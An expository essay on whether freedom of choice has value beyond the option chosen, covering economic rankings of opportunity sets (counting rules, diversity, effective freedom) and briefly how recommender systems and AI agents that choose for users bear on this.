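# The value of choosing for oneself, and what recommender systems do to it

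## What does it mean to value choosing, apart from what one gets?

The value of choice is the value to a person of having options and picking among them herself. Economists and philosophers both study it. Welfare economists, who assess how well off people are, have mostly looked at what a person ends up with, such as a job, a meal or a basket of goods. In a smaller body of work since about 1980, researchers have asked whether the options she turned down and how the decision came about should also count.

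In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist James Foster (2010) imagines a graduate called Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one version, civil engineering is the only career open to her, and she takes it. In another, she has a broad range of plausible and desirable careers and picks civil engineering. Her salary and working day are the same in both. If Jill is still better off with the range, or freer in a way that matters, the difference has to come from the careers she did not take or from how she came to the one she took.

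### The standard answer

Economists call the options from which a person can pick exactly one her opportunity set, or menu. A bag of groceries is not a menu in this sense, because its owner gets everything in it. The usual way to value a menu is by its best option alone, and that value is the menu's indirect utility. If u(x) stands for how much Jill values option x, then a menu A is worth

V(A) = the highest u(x) among the options x in A,

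and A is at least as good as another menu B exactly when A's best option is at least as good as B's. The survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), *Ranking Sets of Objects*, reports a result of the economist David Kreps that shows what this rule commits one to. Whenever A is at least as good as B, throwing all of B's options in with A must leave the person exactly as well off as with A alone. Anyone who ranks menus consistently and accepts that condition is ranking them by their best option, under some preference or other.

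For Jill this means that the other careers add nothing. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, worked through the same implication for a shopper. Her budget set is all the bundles of goods she can afford. On the standard theory, shrinking this set makes her no worse off as long as it still contains her favourite bundle, even if that bundle is the only one left and she has no choice at all.

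This view has much in its favor. Someone who gets the best thing she could have had has little reason to complain about the result, and a long menu takes time to read. Even Foster, who thinks the wider range does make Jill freer, requires that the extra options have some positive value and that the extra burden of deciding not outweigh the benefit.

Distinguishing two kinds of value makes it easier to see what the standard answer leaves out. The instrumental value of choice is what choosing is worth because it leads to a better result. For example, people who can choose between jobs tend to find one that suits them, and nobody in this debate denies that this is worth something. The intrinsic value of choice is what choosing is worth to a person even when the result would be equally good without it. People disagree about whether choice has any intrinsic value, and their disagreement does not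 follow the division between political left and right. Sen observes that Milton Friedman defended people's freedom to choose mainly because it is so productive, while James Buchanan, another economist who championed economic freedom, defended liberty on grounds other than its results. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual freedoms by their effect on the allocation of resources, while Karl Marx, on Sen's reading, valued people's control over their own activity for itself.

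Sen also warns against concluding that Jill's freedom is unchanged just because she made the same choice. How much freedom she has is a separate question from how much that freedom is worth to her. Losing the other careers reduces her freedom even if it turns out to do her no harm, and anyone who thinks the loss harmless has to argue for that separately.

Barberà and colleagues have a small test that separates some of the positions. Take two options, x and y, and a person who prefers x. Ask her to rank three menus: x alone, y alone, and both together. If she cares only about the result, and is sure of her preference, she will be indifferent between having both and having x alone. If she also cares about choosing, she will put the menu with both options on top. (A judge who looked at freedom and ignored quality altogether would put it on top too, and would then call x alone and y alone equal,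 which is where rules that count options begin.)

In this test, preferring the larger menu does not by itself show that a person values choosing for its own sake. Someone who cares only about results will also want both options if she is unsure whether she will still prefer x when the time comes, or whether x will still be available. An experimenter who wants to measure the intrinsic value of choice must first rule out such doubts.

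### Opportunity and process

So far the two versions of Jill's life have differed only in the options open to her. Foster also describes three versions in which the way the decision is made is flawed. In the first, which he calls agenda manipulation, her society regards most careers, including engineering, as unsuitable for women and removes them before she can choose. In the second, preference manipulation, her village presses her to go along with a local chieftain's wishes. In the third, choice manipulation, a nameless official makes the choice for her. Each would probably lead her to a different job than a free choice would (she becomes a teacher in Foster's example). But he argues that even if the job were the same, the flawed process could well change what we think of the outcome.

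These cases rely on Sen's distinction between the opportunity and process aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect concerns what a person is really able to do or have. The process aspect concerns how things come about, and in particular whether she decides for herself or someone else decides for her. Sen also includes other things under process, such as the right to a fair trial, but Jill's case concerns who makes the decision and under what pressure.

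*Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004) uses the example of a woman called Rima, who has decided after some thought to go out for the evening. If the authoritarian guardians of her society make her stay at home, they take away both something she wanted to do and the decision itself. If they order her to go out instead, she spends the evening exactly as she had planned, but they still plainly violate her freedom. The violation is first of all one of process, since she does what she would have done anyway. Had the guardians made her stay in and polish other people's shoes, they would have damaged her opportunities much more and the process just as much.

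A list of options can miss the process aspect completely. Barberà and colleagues imagine a man who cannot become a professional footballer, either because of a physical handicap or because he is black and the state bars black players. His remaining careers could be identical in the two cases, but many people would say that the racial ban takes away more of his freedom. A ranking based only on the available options has to treat the cases alike. Barberà and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that most of the formal work takes the set of options as given and does not examine how it came about.

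The two aspects can overlap, however. Sen allows that the order to go out may also reduce Rima's opportunities, because a plausible account of opportunity can include having alternatives and choosing freely among them. This invites the objection that Rima's outcome may not be the same in both cases. If "going out because one chose to" and "going out under orders" are different outcomes, an economist who describes them properly can still judge people's lives by outcomes alone.

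Sen had developed this idea himself in the 1987 lecture. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only someone who could have eaten can fast. He proposed writing x/S for choosing x from the menu S. If the menu shrinks to T, the person may still end up with x, but the outcome is now x/T rather than x/S. Sen wrote, "Doing x and choosing to do x are, in general, not equivalent." In this notation Jill's two lives have different outcomes, which explains how they could differ in value.

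Sen acknowledged a problem with describing an outcome partly by the menu it was chosen from. Economists check whether a person's choices are consistent by asking, for example, whether someone who picks x from a large menu also picks x from any smaller menu that still contains it. If x from the large menu and x from the small one count as different things, nobody can fail the check, so passing it is no longer evidence of consistency. Sen took this as a reason to think less of the check. To find out what choosing is worth, it seems more useful to keep "result" in its narrow sense (the job, the evening out) and ask what the choosing adds to it. A broader sense would count the choosing as part of the result, when the question is whether choosing has value apart from the result.

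### Five accounts of why freedom has value

If choosing does add something, what is it? Barberà and colleagues set out five answers, and note that the list is far from complete.

Two accounts of freedom's value depend on the person's own preferences. On the first, freedom is worth the utility it lets her reach, judged by her present preferences. This is indirect utility again, so Jill, who prefers engineering, loses nothing when it is her only option. On the second, freedom is valuable for its flexibility. She may not know what she will want when the time comes, and a larger menu lets her adapt. In Foster's example, Jill is undecided between teaching and engineering, so having both careers open is worth something to her, which it would not be if she were certain.

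Two more arguments go back to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. One is that a diverse society is desirable in itself, and that letting individuals choose is an effective way to keep it diverse in the long run. The other is that the act of choosing develops a person's faculties. This is plausible only where the choice takes some thought, which picking a good apple over a rotten one does not.

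The last of these belongs to a libertarian tradition, which Barberà and colleagues illustrate by quoting the philosopher Robert Nozick. In this view, a person gives her life meaning by shaping it according to an overall plan, and to do that she has to make the choices about it herself.

The survey classes only this last account as one of intrinsic value, since the other four treat freedom as a means to something else. This is correct but can mislead, because Mill's two arguments do not depend on Jill getting a better job. If an official assigned her to the ideal post, she would still miss the practice of working out what she wanted, and a society that assigned everyone their jobs might become more uniform even if every assignment were a good one. These benefits are results of choosing, but they come later or go to other people. Showing that Jill is just as happy with her job either way would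 therefore settle the matter only for someone who holds the first account.

None of the five says that more options are always better. How much an option adds depends on what it lets someone do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that the chance to buy a tenth brand of washing powder has a rather different significance from the chance to vote.

### Recommenders, and an evening with three films

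A recommender is a system that ranks or selects options for a person by predicting her response. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) describes its purpose as helping people decide in settings that are rich in information. Typically it scores a set of candidates and shows the user a ranked list, as in the simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). An AI agent also carries out the choice, for instance by buying or booking. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model such an agent as a function that returns a single item from each menu, the best one according to some preference, which need not be the preference of the person it serves. Suppose the preference is hers and the prediction is right, so that she gets exactly what she would have picked. Her situation is then close to that of Sen's shopper, whose budget set has shrunk to her favourite bundle. Judged by indirect utility,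 she has lost nothing, and she has saved herself the trouble of looking. Whether she has lost anything else depends on which of the other accounts hold, and on how easily she can still reach the options that the system passed over.

Suppose, as a numerical example, that a viewer has time for one film in the evening and can choose a comedy, a thriller or a documentary. During the day she cannot tell whether she will be tired by then (probability 0.6) or alert (probability 0.4). The table shows how much she would value each film in either case. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

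| Film | Value when tired (probability 0.6) | Value when alert (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 10 | 5 |
| Thriller | 6 | 8 |
| Documentary | 4 | 10 |

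## Can freedom of choice be measured by counting options?

The simplest way to measure how much freedom a menu offers is to count its options. By that measure, a viewer who can pick from a comedy, a thriller and a documentary is freer than one who can pick from only two of them, and the values in the film table make no difference. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three harmless-looking axioms has to accept this rule, even though it looks too crude to defend.

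### Three axioms and a proof

Write A ≽ B for "menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B", A ≻ B for "more freedom" and A ∼ B for "the same freedom". The proof assumes that the ranking is transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ E, then A ≽ E. The axioms, under the names that Barberà and colleagues use, are:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ∼ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice at all, whatever the option is.
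- Simple expansion monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Two options offer some choice, and one offers none.
- Strong independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both menus, or removing it from both, leaves their ranking as it was.

Call the films C, T and D. The no-choice axiom gives {C} ∼ {T} ∼ {D}, which settles the menus with one film.

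By independence, adding the comedy to both sides of {T} ∼ {D} gives {C, T} ∼ {C, D}. Adding the thriller to both sides of {C} ∼ {D} gives {C, T} ∼ {T, D}. All three two-film menus therefore offer the same freedom. Expansion gives {C, T} ≻ {C}, and since the pairs are all equal and the single films are all equal, every pair offers more freedom than any single film.

Adding the documentary to both sides of {C, T} ≻ {C} gives {C, T, D} ≻ {C, D}, so the full menu of three films ranks above every pair. This ranks all seven possible menus by size.

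In larger collections, two menus of the same size may have no option in common, so the argument needs one more step. If there is also a western, W, then {C, T} and {D, W} have no film in common, but {C, D} shares one with each. Removing the comedy from {C, T} and {C, D} leaves {T} and {D}, which are equal, so {C, T} ∼ {C, D}. The same reasoning with the documentary gives {C, D} ∼ {D, W}, and by transitivity {C, T} ∼ {D, W}. This works at every size. Once all menus with n options are equal, any two menus with n + 1 options are equal too, either because they share an option or because a third menu of that size shares an option with each. Finally, if A has more options than B, then a part of A with as many options as B is equal to B. Putting back each remaining option adds freedom, by expansion and independence together, so A ≻ B.

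Conversely, counting satisfies all three axioms, which completes the proof. The axioms imply that any two menus can be compared, so this doesn't have to be a separate assumption.

### Which axiom is to blame?

Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend the rule, which their summary of the paper calls "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), the philosopher Martin van Hees says they saw the result as a sort of impossibility theorem, because the rule is so naive that at least one of the axioms must be rejected. They suggested rejecting independence.

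Foster loosened the axioms one at a time and concluded that a different one, the no-choice axiom, drives the result. If a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, just one more ranking becomes possible, the trivial one on which all menus are equal. If the half of independence that concerns removing options is dropped as well, the remaining rankings count options up to some limit and then stop. (With a limit of two, a second film adds freedom and a third adds nothing.) All of these rankings still ignore what the options are. An earlier observation by the economist Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert, in *Freedom of choice* (1993), supports Foster's conclusion. Without the no-choice axiom, one can give each option its own positive weight and rank menus by total weight, and still satisfy the other two axioms. Counting options is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

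Both diagnoses seem right, because they concern different faults. The no-choice axiom leaves out the quality of the options, which is why Sen, who thinks freedom depends on preferences, rejected it. The independence axiom leaves out how options relate to each other. Weighting the options would fix only the first fault, since an option would add the same weight to every menu, even one that already has something almost identical.

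### Shares instead of totals

The philosopher Hillel Steiner also counts options, but he expresses the result as a share. He starts from a given list of actions and computes n / (n + n̄), where n is the number of listed actions that a person is free to take and n̄ is the number that she is not free to take. A viewer who may watch three of the ten films in a catalogue scores 0.3. As long as the list stays the same, Steiner's ratio and the plain count rank people identically. But the ratio also depends on what whoever draws up the list chooses to include. If the catalogue grows to twenty films and she may still watch only three, the count stays at three and the ratio falls to 0.15.

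A ratio can capture a difference that a plain count misses, however. Barberà and colleagues describe one, from earlier work by van Hees, that divides the number of permitted options by the number technically feasible for the person. Suppose the man who cannot become a footballer has ten other careers open to him. With the handicap, he may pursue all ten of his feasible careers. Under the racial ban, he may pursue ten of eleven, so the ratio is lower, as it should be. But the ratio is also at its maximum for someone who has only one feasible option and is permitted to take it.

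### A second thriller

Suppose the film service adds a second thriller, T′, that is nearly identical to the first. The no-choice axiom gives {T} ∼ {D}. When T′ is added to both menus, independence gives {T, T′} ∼ {D, T′}, so two nearly identical thrillers offer exactly as much freedom as a thriller and a documentary. Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out that, under these axioms, if being limited to a train is equivalent to being limited to a blue car, then a train and a red car have to be equivalent to a blue car and a red car. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) quotes Thomas Aquinas making a similar point, that an angel is worth more than a stone, but two angels need not be worth more than an angel and a stone.

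Van Hees notes that the philosopher Ian Carter does not see this as a problem about freedom, because he denies that the diversity of a person's options affects how free she is. Those who think diversity does matter have tried several ways to fix the counting measure.

Klemisch-Ahlert measures freedom of choice by the range of options on a menu. She treats options as points in a space and draws the smallest convex shape that contains them. On a single scale, this shape is the interval from the lowest option to the highest. A new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the shape.

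Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000) with a rule based on similarity. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu explain the rule in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (2002). One first classifies every pair of options as similar or not similar. One then sorts the menu into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, and counts the groups.

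The table applies the three rules to the films. The range is based on an invented scale of how much concentration each film takes, on which the comedy scores 1, the first thriller 5, the second thriller 5.2 and the documentary 9. Only the two thrillers count as similar.

| Menu | Number of films | Range | Groups of similar films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller, second thriller | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Thriller, documentary | 2 | 4 | 2 |
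| Comedy, documentary | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Comedy, thriller, documentary | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| All four | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Both repairs deal with the two thrillers. But if freedom is measured by the range of options, anything between the extremes adds none, so someone who already has the comedy and the documentary gains no freedom from even the first thriller. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts a similar result for free speech, where she thinks people's freedom depends mainly on the most extreme opinions they may express. Van Hees finds this odd. Many Western countries allow every opinion except those of the extreme right, and Klemisch-Ahlert's ranking would give them less freedom of speech than a society that allowed only the extremes.

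Comparing menus by range also requires placing their options on scales. That may work for consumer goods, but Klemisch-Ahlert repeats another economist's question, Wulf Gaertner's, about how anyone would measure self-respect or taking part in political life. With more than one scale, many menus also can't be compared. If one menu varies widely in length and another in difficulty, neither range may fit inside the other. She therefore considers combining range with number, either by ranking one menu above another only when both criteria agree, or by letting one criterion decide and using the other to break ties. Using a tie-breaker restores some value to options in the middle of the scale, but then a second thriller there again counts as much as the first.

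Counting groups has a different drawback, because it treats similarity as all or nothing. Van Hees points out that if a blue train, a red bus and a glass of red wine are all dissimilar, then a train and a bus offer as much freedom as a train and a glass of wine. An option that resembles two others can also count for nothing. Suppose a comic thriller is similar to both a comedy and a thriller, which are not similar to each other. The comedy and the thriller make two groups, and adding the comic thriller still leaves two, so by this measure it adds no freedom for someone who already has the other films. Someone also has to decide which options are similar, and Bossert and colleagues would leave this to objective judgment or social norms rather than the individual's opinion.

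Similarity can also be treated as a matter of degree, so that a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the options already on the menu. Van Hees tried this and ran into contradictions. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, and the distance between a holiday and a menu is its distance from the nearest holiday on the menu. Suppose also that the menus {1} and {4} offer equal freedom, so {1} ∼ {4}. Adding three weeks to both gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}, because three is further from one than from four. Adding two weeks next preserves the ranking, because two is one week from the nearest option on either menu, so {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But by the same reasoning, adding two weeks first and three weeks second gives the opposite ranking of the same two menus, {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

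Using the furthest option instead of the nearest, or a mixture of the two, also leads to contradictions. Adding up the distances to all the options gives a consistent ranking, but a near-copy can then add more freedom than a clearly different option. Bervoets and Gravel avoid contradiction with a measure that needs less information. It requires only an ordering of pairs of options by how dissimilar they are, and it ranks each menu by its most dissimilar pair. In their own example, a choice between going on foot and by train then offers as much diversity as a choice among foot, train, car and bicycle, which they concede is counterintuitive. Bossert and colleagues avoid this result by removing options one at a time, starting with the one closest to the rest, and adding up the distances as they go. Their method requires distances precise enough to say that one pair is twice as far apart as another.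 It is hard to see how anyone could measure such distances between films, let alone careers.

### Budgets and other people

Counting also fails when menus are infinite. A shopper who can buy any amount of bread and milk within her budget has infinitely many bundles to pick from, and so does a shopper with twice the money. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, extended their approach to menus of this kind. The natural counterpart of counting is to rank these menus by volume. With two goods, an income m and prices p and q, the affordable bundles form a triangle with area m² / (2pq), so doubling the shopper's income quadruples the area. But any finite menu has a volume of zero, so a choice among a hundred separate bundles scores the same as no choice.

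The economist Kaushik Basu raised a deeper difficulty with treating a budget as a menu. So far a menu has been a list of things a person can have simply by choosing them. In a market with two people and two goods, hardly anything fits that description. The first trader can afford many bundles at the going prices, but if she tried to buy a different one, the prices might move, and she might no longer be able to afford it unless the other trader changed his plans to suit. As Barberà and colleagues point out, she can secure by herself only what she already owns, or less. The problem fades when there are so many traders that none of them affects the price. It arises generally in other settings, and in 2001 they knew of no published work that solved it.

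Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, offer a solution for strategy-proof mechanisms. A mechanism, such as a voting rule or a procedure for assigning school places, is a rule f that turns everyone's reported preferences into an outcome. It is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. A person's menu is the set of outcomes f(p, r) she can bring about by varying her own report p while everyone else's reports r stay fixed. Basteck and Lojkine count the outcomes on this menu, treating two as one if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. This ignores differences that could never matter to her, such as what a stranger receives. But a second thriller still counts as another option if she might slightly prefer one thriller to the other.

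If three flatmates share three films by picking one each in a fixed order, the first has a menu of three, the second has two, and the third gets the one left. The second flatmate's menu depends on what the first one wants, but once that is settled, her options can be counted. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter has a menu of two outcomes if her vote decides the result and one otherwise, so the expected size of her menu is 1 plus the probability that her vote is decisive. That probability connects the count to the standard indices of voting power.

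On average, the flatmates have two films each to choose from. Basteck and Lojkine prove that this average would be the same under any procedure that is efficient and that no group can manipulate. When n people each receive one of n objects and their preferences are independent and completely random, the average expected menu under every such procedure has (n + 1)/2 objects, so these procedures differ only in how they distribute freedom among people.

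Their main result links freedom to welfare. Suppose that any outcome on offer might be a person's favourite, and let A and B be strategy-proof mechanisms. Then A always gives her at least as good an outcome as B if and only if her menu under A always contains her menu under B. A strategy-proof mechanism gives her the best option on her menu, so she cannot do worse under A if its menu contains everything on B's. Conversely, if A's menu left out some outcome z that B's included, and z were her favourite, she would get z under B and something worse under A. It follows that if no strategy-proof mechanism can make someone better off than A does without harming anyone else, then none can enlarge someone's menu without shrinking another's, and vice versa.

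A similar result holds for the number of options. If all of her possible rankings are equally likely, a person with k of n outcomes on her menu gets her favourite with probability k/n, so each added option improves her chances. This is the best justification of counting so far, but it makes the count a measure of how well she can expect to do and does not support the idea that choosing has intrinsic value. Basteck and Lojkine themselves stress that freedom and welfare can diverge in any single case. When a vote is unanimous, for example, everyone gets what she wants, but no single voter could have changed the result.

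The approach also covers only strategy-proof mechanisms. This excludes Basu's market, where a trader can often move the price in her favour by misstating what she wants. The assumptions about preferences can fail even when nobody else is involved, as with the viewer in the film table. Her favourite is the comedy when she is tired and the documentary when she is alert, but never the thriller. Removing the thriller would reduce her count from three to two, but she would never end up with a worse film.

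## Whose preferences decide which options add to freedom?

Suppose one commuter may only hop home on one leg, and another may only walk. Each has one option, so the counting rule ranks them as equally free. In a passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, Sen imagined himself in both positions and called this conclusion absurd, because he would much rather walk.

The example is an objection to the no-choice axiom, {x} ∼ {y}, the starting point for the proof of the counting rule. A similar argument works against the expansion axiom, {x, y} ≻ {x}, because someone who can already walk home gains little freedom from being allowed to hop.

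A defender of counting can reply that the example confuses how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom is worth to her, a distinction van Hees draws. Ordinary usage gives this reply some support. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.) found that a large majority of participants ranked menus by size when judging freedom but used a variety of rules when judging welfare, and that this pattern held across countries. So counting may be close to what most people mean by "more freedom" without explaining why anyone would want it. Sen wrote of "effective freedom", which he thought nobody could assess without looking at preferences.

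Sen seems to have thought that a person's own preferences decide which options add to her freedom, which raises a problem. In the earlier example, Jill's village pressed her to go along with a chieftain's wishes. If that pressure leads her to prefer teaching, then by her own preferences she loses nothing when engineering is no longer an option. She could even make herself freer by learning to like whatever she already has.

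### What a reasonable person might want

The political theorist Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden had proposed a different answer in *Evaluating choice* (1982). They ask which preferences a reasonable person could have in the same position. On a journey home, some reasonable people would rather walk and others would rather take the bus, but none would rather hop than walk. The reasonable preferences need not include Jill's own, so the chieftain cannot make engineering unimportant just by changing what Jill wants.

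An option is significant on a menu if at least one reasonable preference ranks it strictly above every other option on that menu. Taking the bus is significant when the only other option is walking. Hopping is not significant when walking is available, though it might be if the only alternative were crawling.

Jones and Sugden considered three principles:

- No choice: any two menus with one option each offer the same freedom. (Pattanaik and Xu later used the same axiom without knowing of this earlier work.)
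- Adding a significant option: if a new option is significant on the enlarged menu, the enlarged menu offers more freedom.
- Adding an insignificant option: if a new option is not significant on the enlarged menu, freedom stays the same.

Each sounds reasonable, but they contradict one another as soon as there are two options that all reasonable people rank the same way. Walking and hopping will do:

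1. {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant on the larger menu.
2. {hop} ∼ {walk}, because neither menu offers a choice.
3. {walk} ∼ {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant on the larger menu.

Put together, these lines imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself.

One of the principles must therefore be rejected. Using the counting rule means rejecting the one about insignificant options, since under that rule a commuter gains freedom by being allowed to hop. Sen would reject the no-choice principle. Sugden (1998), in *The Metric of Opportunity*, rejected the remaining one, that adding a significant option always adds freedom.

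Barberà and colleagues explain his reason. Suppose Jill has three job offers, none obviously better than the others, and has to think hard about which to take. Then she gets a fourth offer that is obviously better than all three. The new offer is certainly significant, but she no longer has anything to think about. If choice is valuable because it exercises a person's faculties, as Mill argued, or because people give their lives meaning by making such decisions, the fourth offer may make her choice less valuable.

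This is a good argument about deliberation, but Jill still seems to have more opportunities than before, because she can take any of the original three jobs or a better one. She seems only to have less occasion for serious choice. On this view, the three principles conflict partly because they require a single ranking to reflect both opportunity and serious choice.

In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson draws a harsher conclusion from a variation on the same theorem. He sets out five conditions that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable, shows that they cannot all hold, and concludes that it has no intrinsic value. Anyone who disagrees with that conclusion has to reject at least one of the five conditions, much as Sugden rejected one of his own earlier principles.

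### Counting only the options that matter

A natural compromise is to count options but leave out ones like hopping. Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, studied two rules of this kind. The simpler one counts the options on a menu that are best under at least one reasonable preference. Hopping then adds nothing to a menu that includes walking. But a menu with only hopping still scores 1, the same as a menu with only walking, so the rule does not satisfy Sen. It does fit Sugden's argument, because Jill's score falls from 3 to 1 when the obviously better job becomes available.

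Their other rule handles Sen's case by comparing the two menus before counting options. It removes any option that is worse than something on the other menu under every reasonable preference, even if the better alternative differs from one preference to another. When {hop} is compared with {walk}, the rule removes hopping, so {walk} wins by one option to none.

Both rules start from a list of preferences, which economists have interpreted in several ways. The list could contain the preferences of reasonable people, those of everyone in the person's society, or those one person might have when she judges her options from different points of view. If no woman in Jill's village wants to be an engineer, a list of the villagers' actual preferences makes engineering insignificant, so closing the career to women takes no freedom from any of them. Jones and Sugden's list avoids this result only if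 whoever draws it up accepts that a reasonable woman might want to be an engineer.

The economist Clemens Puppe instead started from judgments about freedom and asked what they imply about preferences. An option is essential to a menu if removing it reduces the freedom the menu offers. Puppe's main axiom requires every menu to have at least one essential option. Every option is essential under the counting rule, while only the best option is essential under indirect utility, assuming there are no ties.

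The account so far doesn't mention preferences. Puppe and the economist Klaus Nehring showed that judgments about freedom can nevertheless be described by a list of preferences if they meet two conditions. The first is that extra options never reduce freedom. The second is that an option that adds freedom to a large menu also adds freedom to any smaller part of that menu. Adding the options of B to menu A then leaves freedom unchanged exactly when, under every preference on the list, each option in B is no better than something already in A. Someone who refuses to talk about preferences but accepts both conditions therefore still ranks such additions as if she had a list in mind. However, more than one list may fit her judgments, and the proof doesn't show that the preferences belong to anybody.

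Once we know which options are essential, we still need a way to compare two menus with different options. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, characterised a rule that pools the two menus, finds the essential options in the pool, and ranks higher the menu that contains more of them. This rule can go wrong. Suppose a film service has two comedies, a clean copy of a thriller, and three damaged copies of the thriller, one with poor sound, one with a poor picture and one with a scene missing. All reasonable viewers prefer the clean copy to any damaged one, but may otherwise have any preferences.

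The three damaged copies rank above the two comedies, by three essential options to two, and the two comedies rank above the clean copy, by two to one. But the clean copy ranks above the three damaged copies, by one to zero, because nobody would choose a damaged copy when the clean one is in the pool. The ranking is therefore circular. Pattanaik and Xu's rule of striking out options before counting gives the same scores here, so its ranking is circular too.

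Puppe and Xu show that their rule avoids such circles only under very restrictive conditions. They take this as a sign that ranking freedom requires knowing more than which options are essential, such as how similar the options are or how strongly people prefer them.

### Effective freedom

Foster avoids circular rankings by allowing some pairs of menus to be incomparable. He starts with a list of preferences the person might have. Menu A offers at least as much effective freedom as menu B if, under every preference on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. A offers strictly more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one of those preferences.

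How much we can conclude from this rule depends on how many preference orderings are on the list. A tired viewer ranks the comedy first, the thriller second and the documentary third, and an alert viewer ranks them in reverse. The table compares menus for a viewer who is certainly tired, one who might be either tired or alert, and one who might have any of the six possible orderings of the three films.

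| Menus compared | Certainly tired | Tired or alert | Any of six orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy or documentary, against all three films | Equal | Equal | All three offer more |
| Comedy or documentary, against comedy or thriller | Equal | Comedy or documentary offers more | No ranking |
| Comedy only, against documentary only | Comedy offers more | No ranking | No ranking |

If the list contains only one preference, effective freedom is the same as indirect utility, which ranks each menu by its best option. All menus that include the comedy are equally good, and the rule can compare any two menus.

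When both viewers' preferences count, the documentary becomes valuable because the alert viewer wants it. The thriller still adds nothing to a menu that has the other two films, because neither viewer would pick it. The tired and the alert viewer disagree about every pair of films, but they agree that a menu of the comedy and the documentary is better than one of the comedy and the thriller. The tired viewer gets the comedy from either menu, and the alert viewer gets the documentary instead of the thriller.

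With all six preferences on the list, any of the films might be someone's favorite. One menu then offers at least as much effective freedom as another only if it contains everything the other does (set inclusion). This rule is hard to dispute, but it leaves most comparisons open. For example, it can't rank a menu of three excellent films above a menu with only a dreadful fourth.

Menus are much easier to compare when preferences partly agree about quality. Foster adapts an example from Sen with three good options and three bad ones. Every preference on the list ranks each good option above each bad one, but the preferences may differ in any way within the two groups. A menu with a good option then always offers more effective freedom than a menu without one. If both menus have good options, the bad ones don't affect the comparison.

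Under Sen's stricter test, A ranks at least as high as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every preference. The comedy and the documentary fail this test against the comedy and the thriller, since no single film suits both the tired and the alert viewer. Foster argues that Sen's test fits a person who has to pick before she knows which preference she will have. If she can wait until she knows, the test rules out sensible comparisons for no good reason.

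Foster also fills the gaps in his own ranking by counting the options that a menu effectively offers. These are the options on the menu, plus any other option that no preference on the list ranks above everything on the menu. For someone who is certain to be tired, a menu with only the comedy effectively offers all three films, because a tired person would prefer neither of the others to it. For someone who might have any of the six orderings, the same menu effectively offers only the comedy, because some orderings rank each of the other films above it.

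At one extreme, this count ranks menus by their best option, and at the other it is Pattanaik and Xu's plain count. The plain count is a reasonable way to rank menus for somebody who knows nothing about what people might want, but most people know something about whether anyone would want to hop.

### Quality and number together

Other economists keep a single preference and consider the number of options separately. Barberà and colleagues describe several rules that Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu published in 1994. One ranks menus by their best option and uses the number of options only to break ties. Another ranks menus by the number of options first and uses the best option to break ties.

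The two rules satisfy many of the same axioms, and the choice between them depends on how we judge a simple case. Suppose a viewer prefers the comedy to the thriller and the thriller to the documentary. Under the quality-first rule, she is better off with the comedy alone than with a choice between the thriller and the documentary. The number-first rule ranks these the other way round.

Both rules are hard to accept in extreme cases. Under the quality-first rule, one slightly better film outweighs a hundred that are nearly as good, and under the number-first rule, two dreadful films outweigh one masterpiece.

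A more cautious rule in the same paper ranks one menu at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both quality and number. It does not rank the comedy alone against the other two films together. Another rule compares the best options on both menus, then the second-best, and so on until they differ. If one menu runs out first, the longer menu ranks higher. This rule ranks a menu of the comedy and the thriller above one of the comedy and the documentary, even though the viewer would watch the comedy in both cases.

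Sen's cautious rule, from 1991, ranks one menu above another only if each option on the lower menu can be paired with its own option on the higher menu that is at least as good. Foster calculates that with five options in a strict order, this rule leaves about 15 percent of comparisons undecided, compared with about 10 percent for the cautious rule about quality and number.

Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen proposed scoring a menu by a weighted sum of its quality and the number of options on it. They measure quality by counting the conceivable options that are no better than the menu's best one. The comedy alone scores 3 for quality and 1 for number, while the thriller and the documentary together score 2 and 2. With equal weights the two menus tie at 4, so whoever sets the weights decides which one ranks higher.

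When menus are ranked by combining their number of options with their quality, adding the same option to both can reverse the ranking. In Foster's example, one menu has three options and a quality of 7, and another has four options and a quality of 5. Their averages are 5 and 4.5, so the shorter menu ranks higher. If both gain an option with a quality of 8, the averages become 6 and 6.5, and the longer menu ranks higher. This happens because both menus now have a quality of 8 and differ only in their number of options.

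Foster's more basic objection is that combining quality and number looks ad hoc unless someone explains why options a person will certainly turn down are worth anything to her. Under effective freedom, extra options have value because she might turn out to want them, whereas a weighted sum includes number with no explanation of why it matters.

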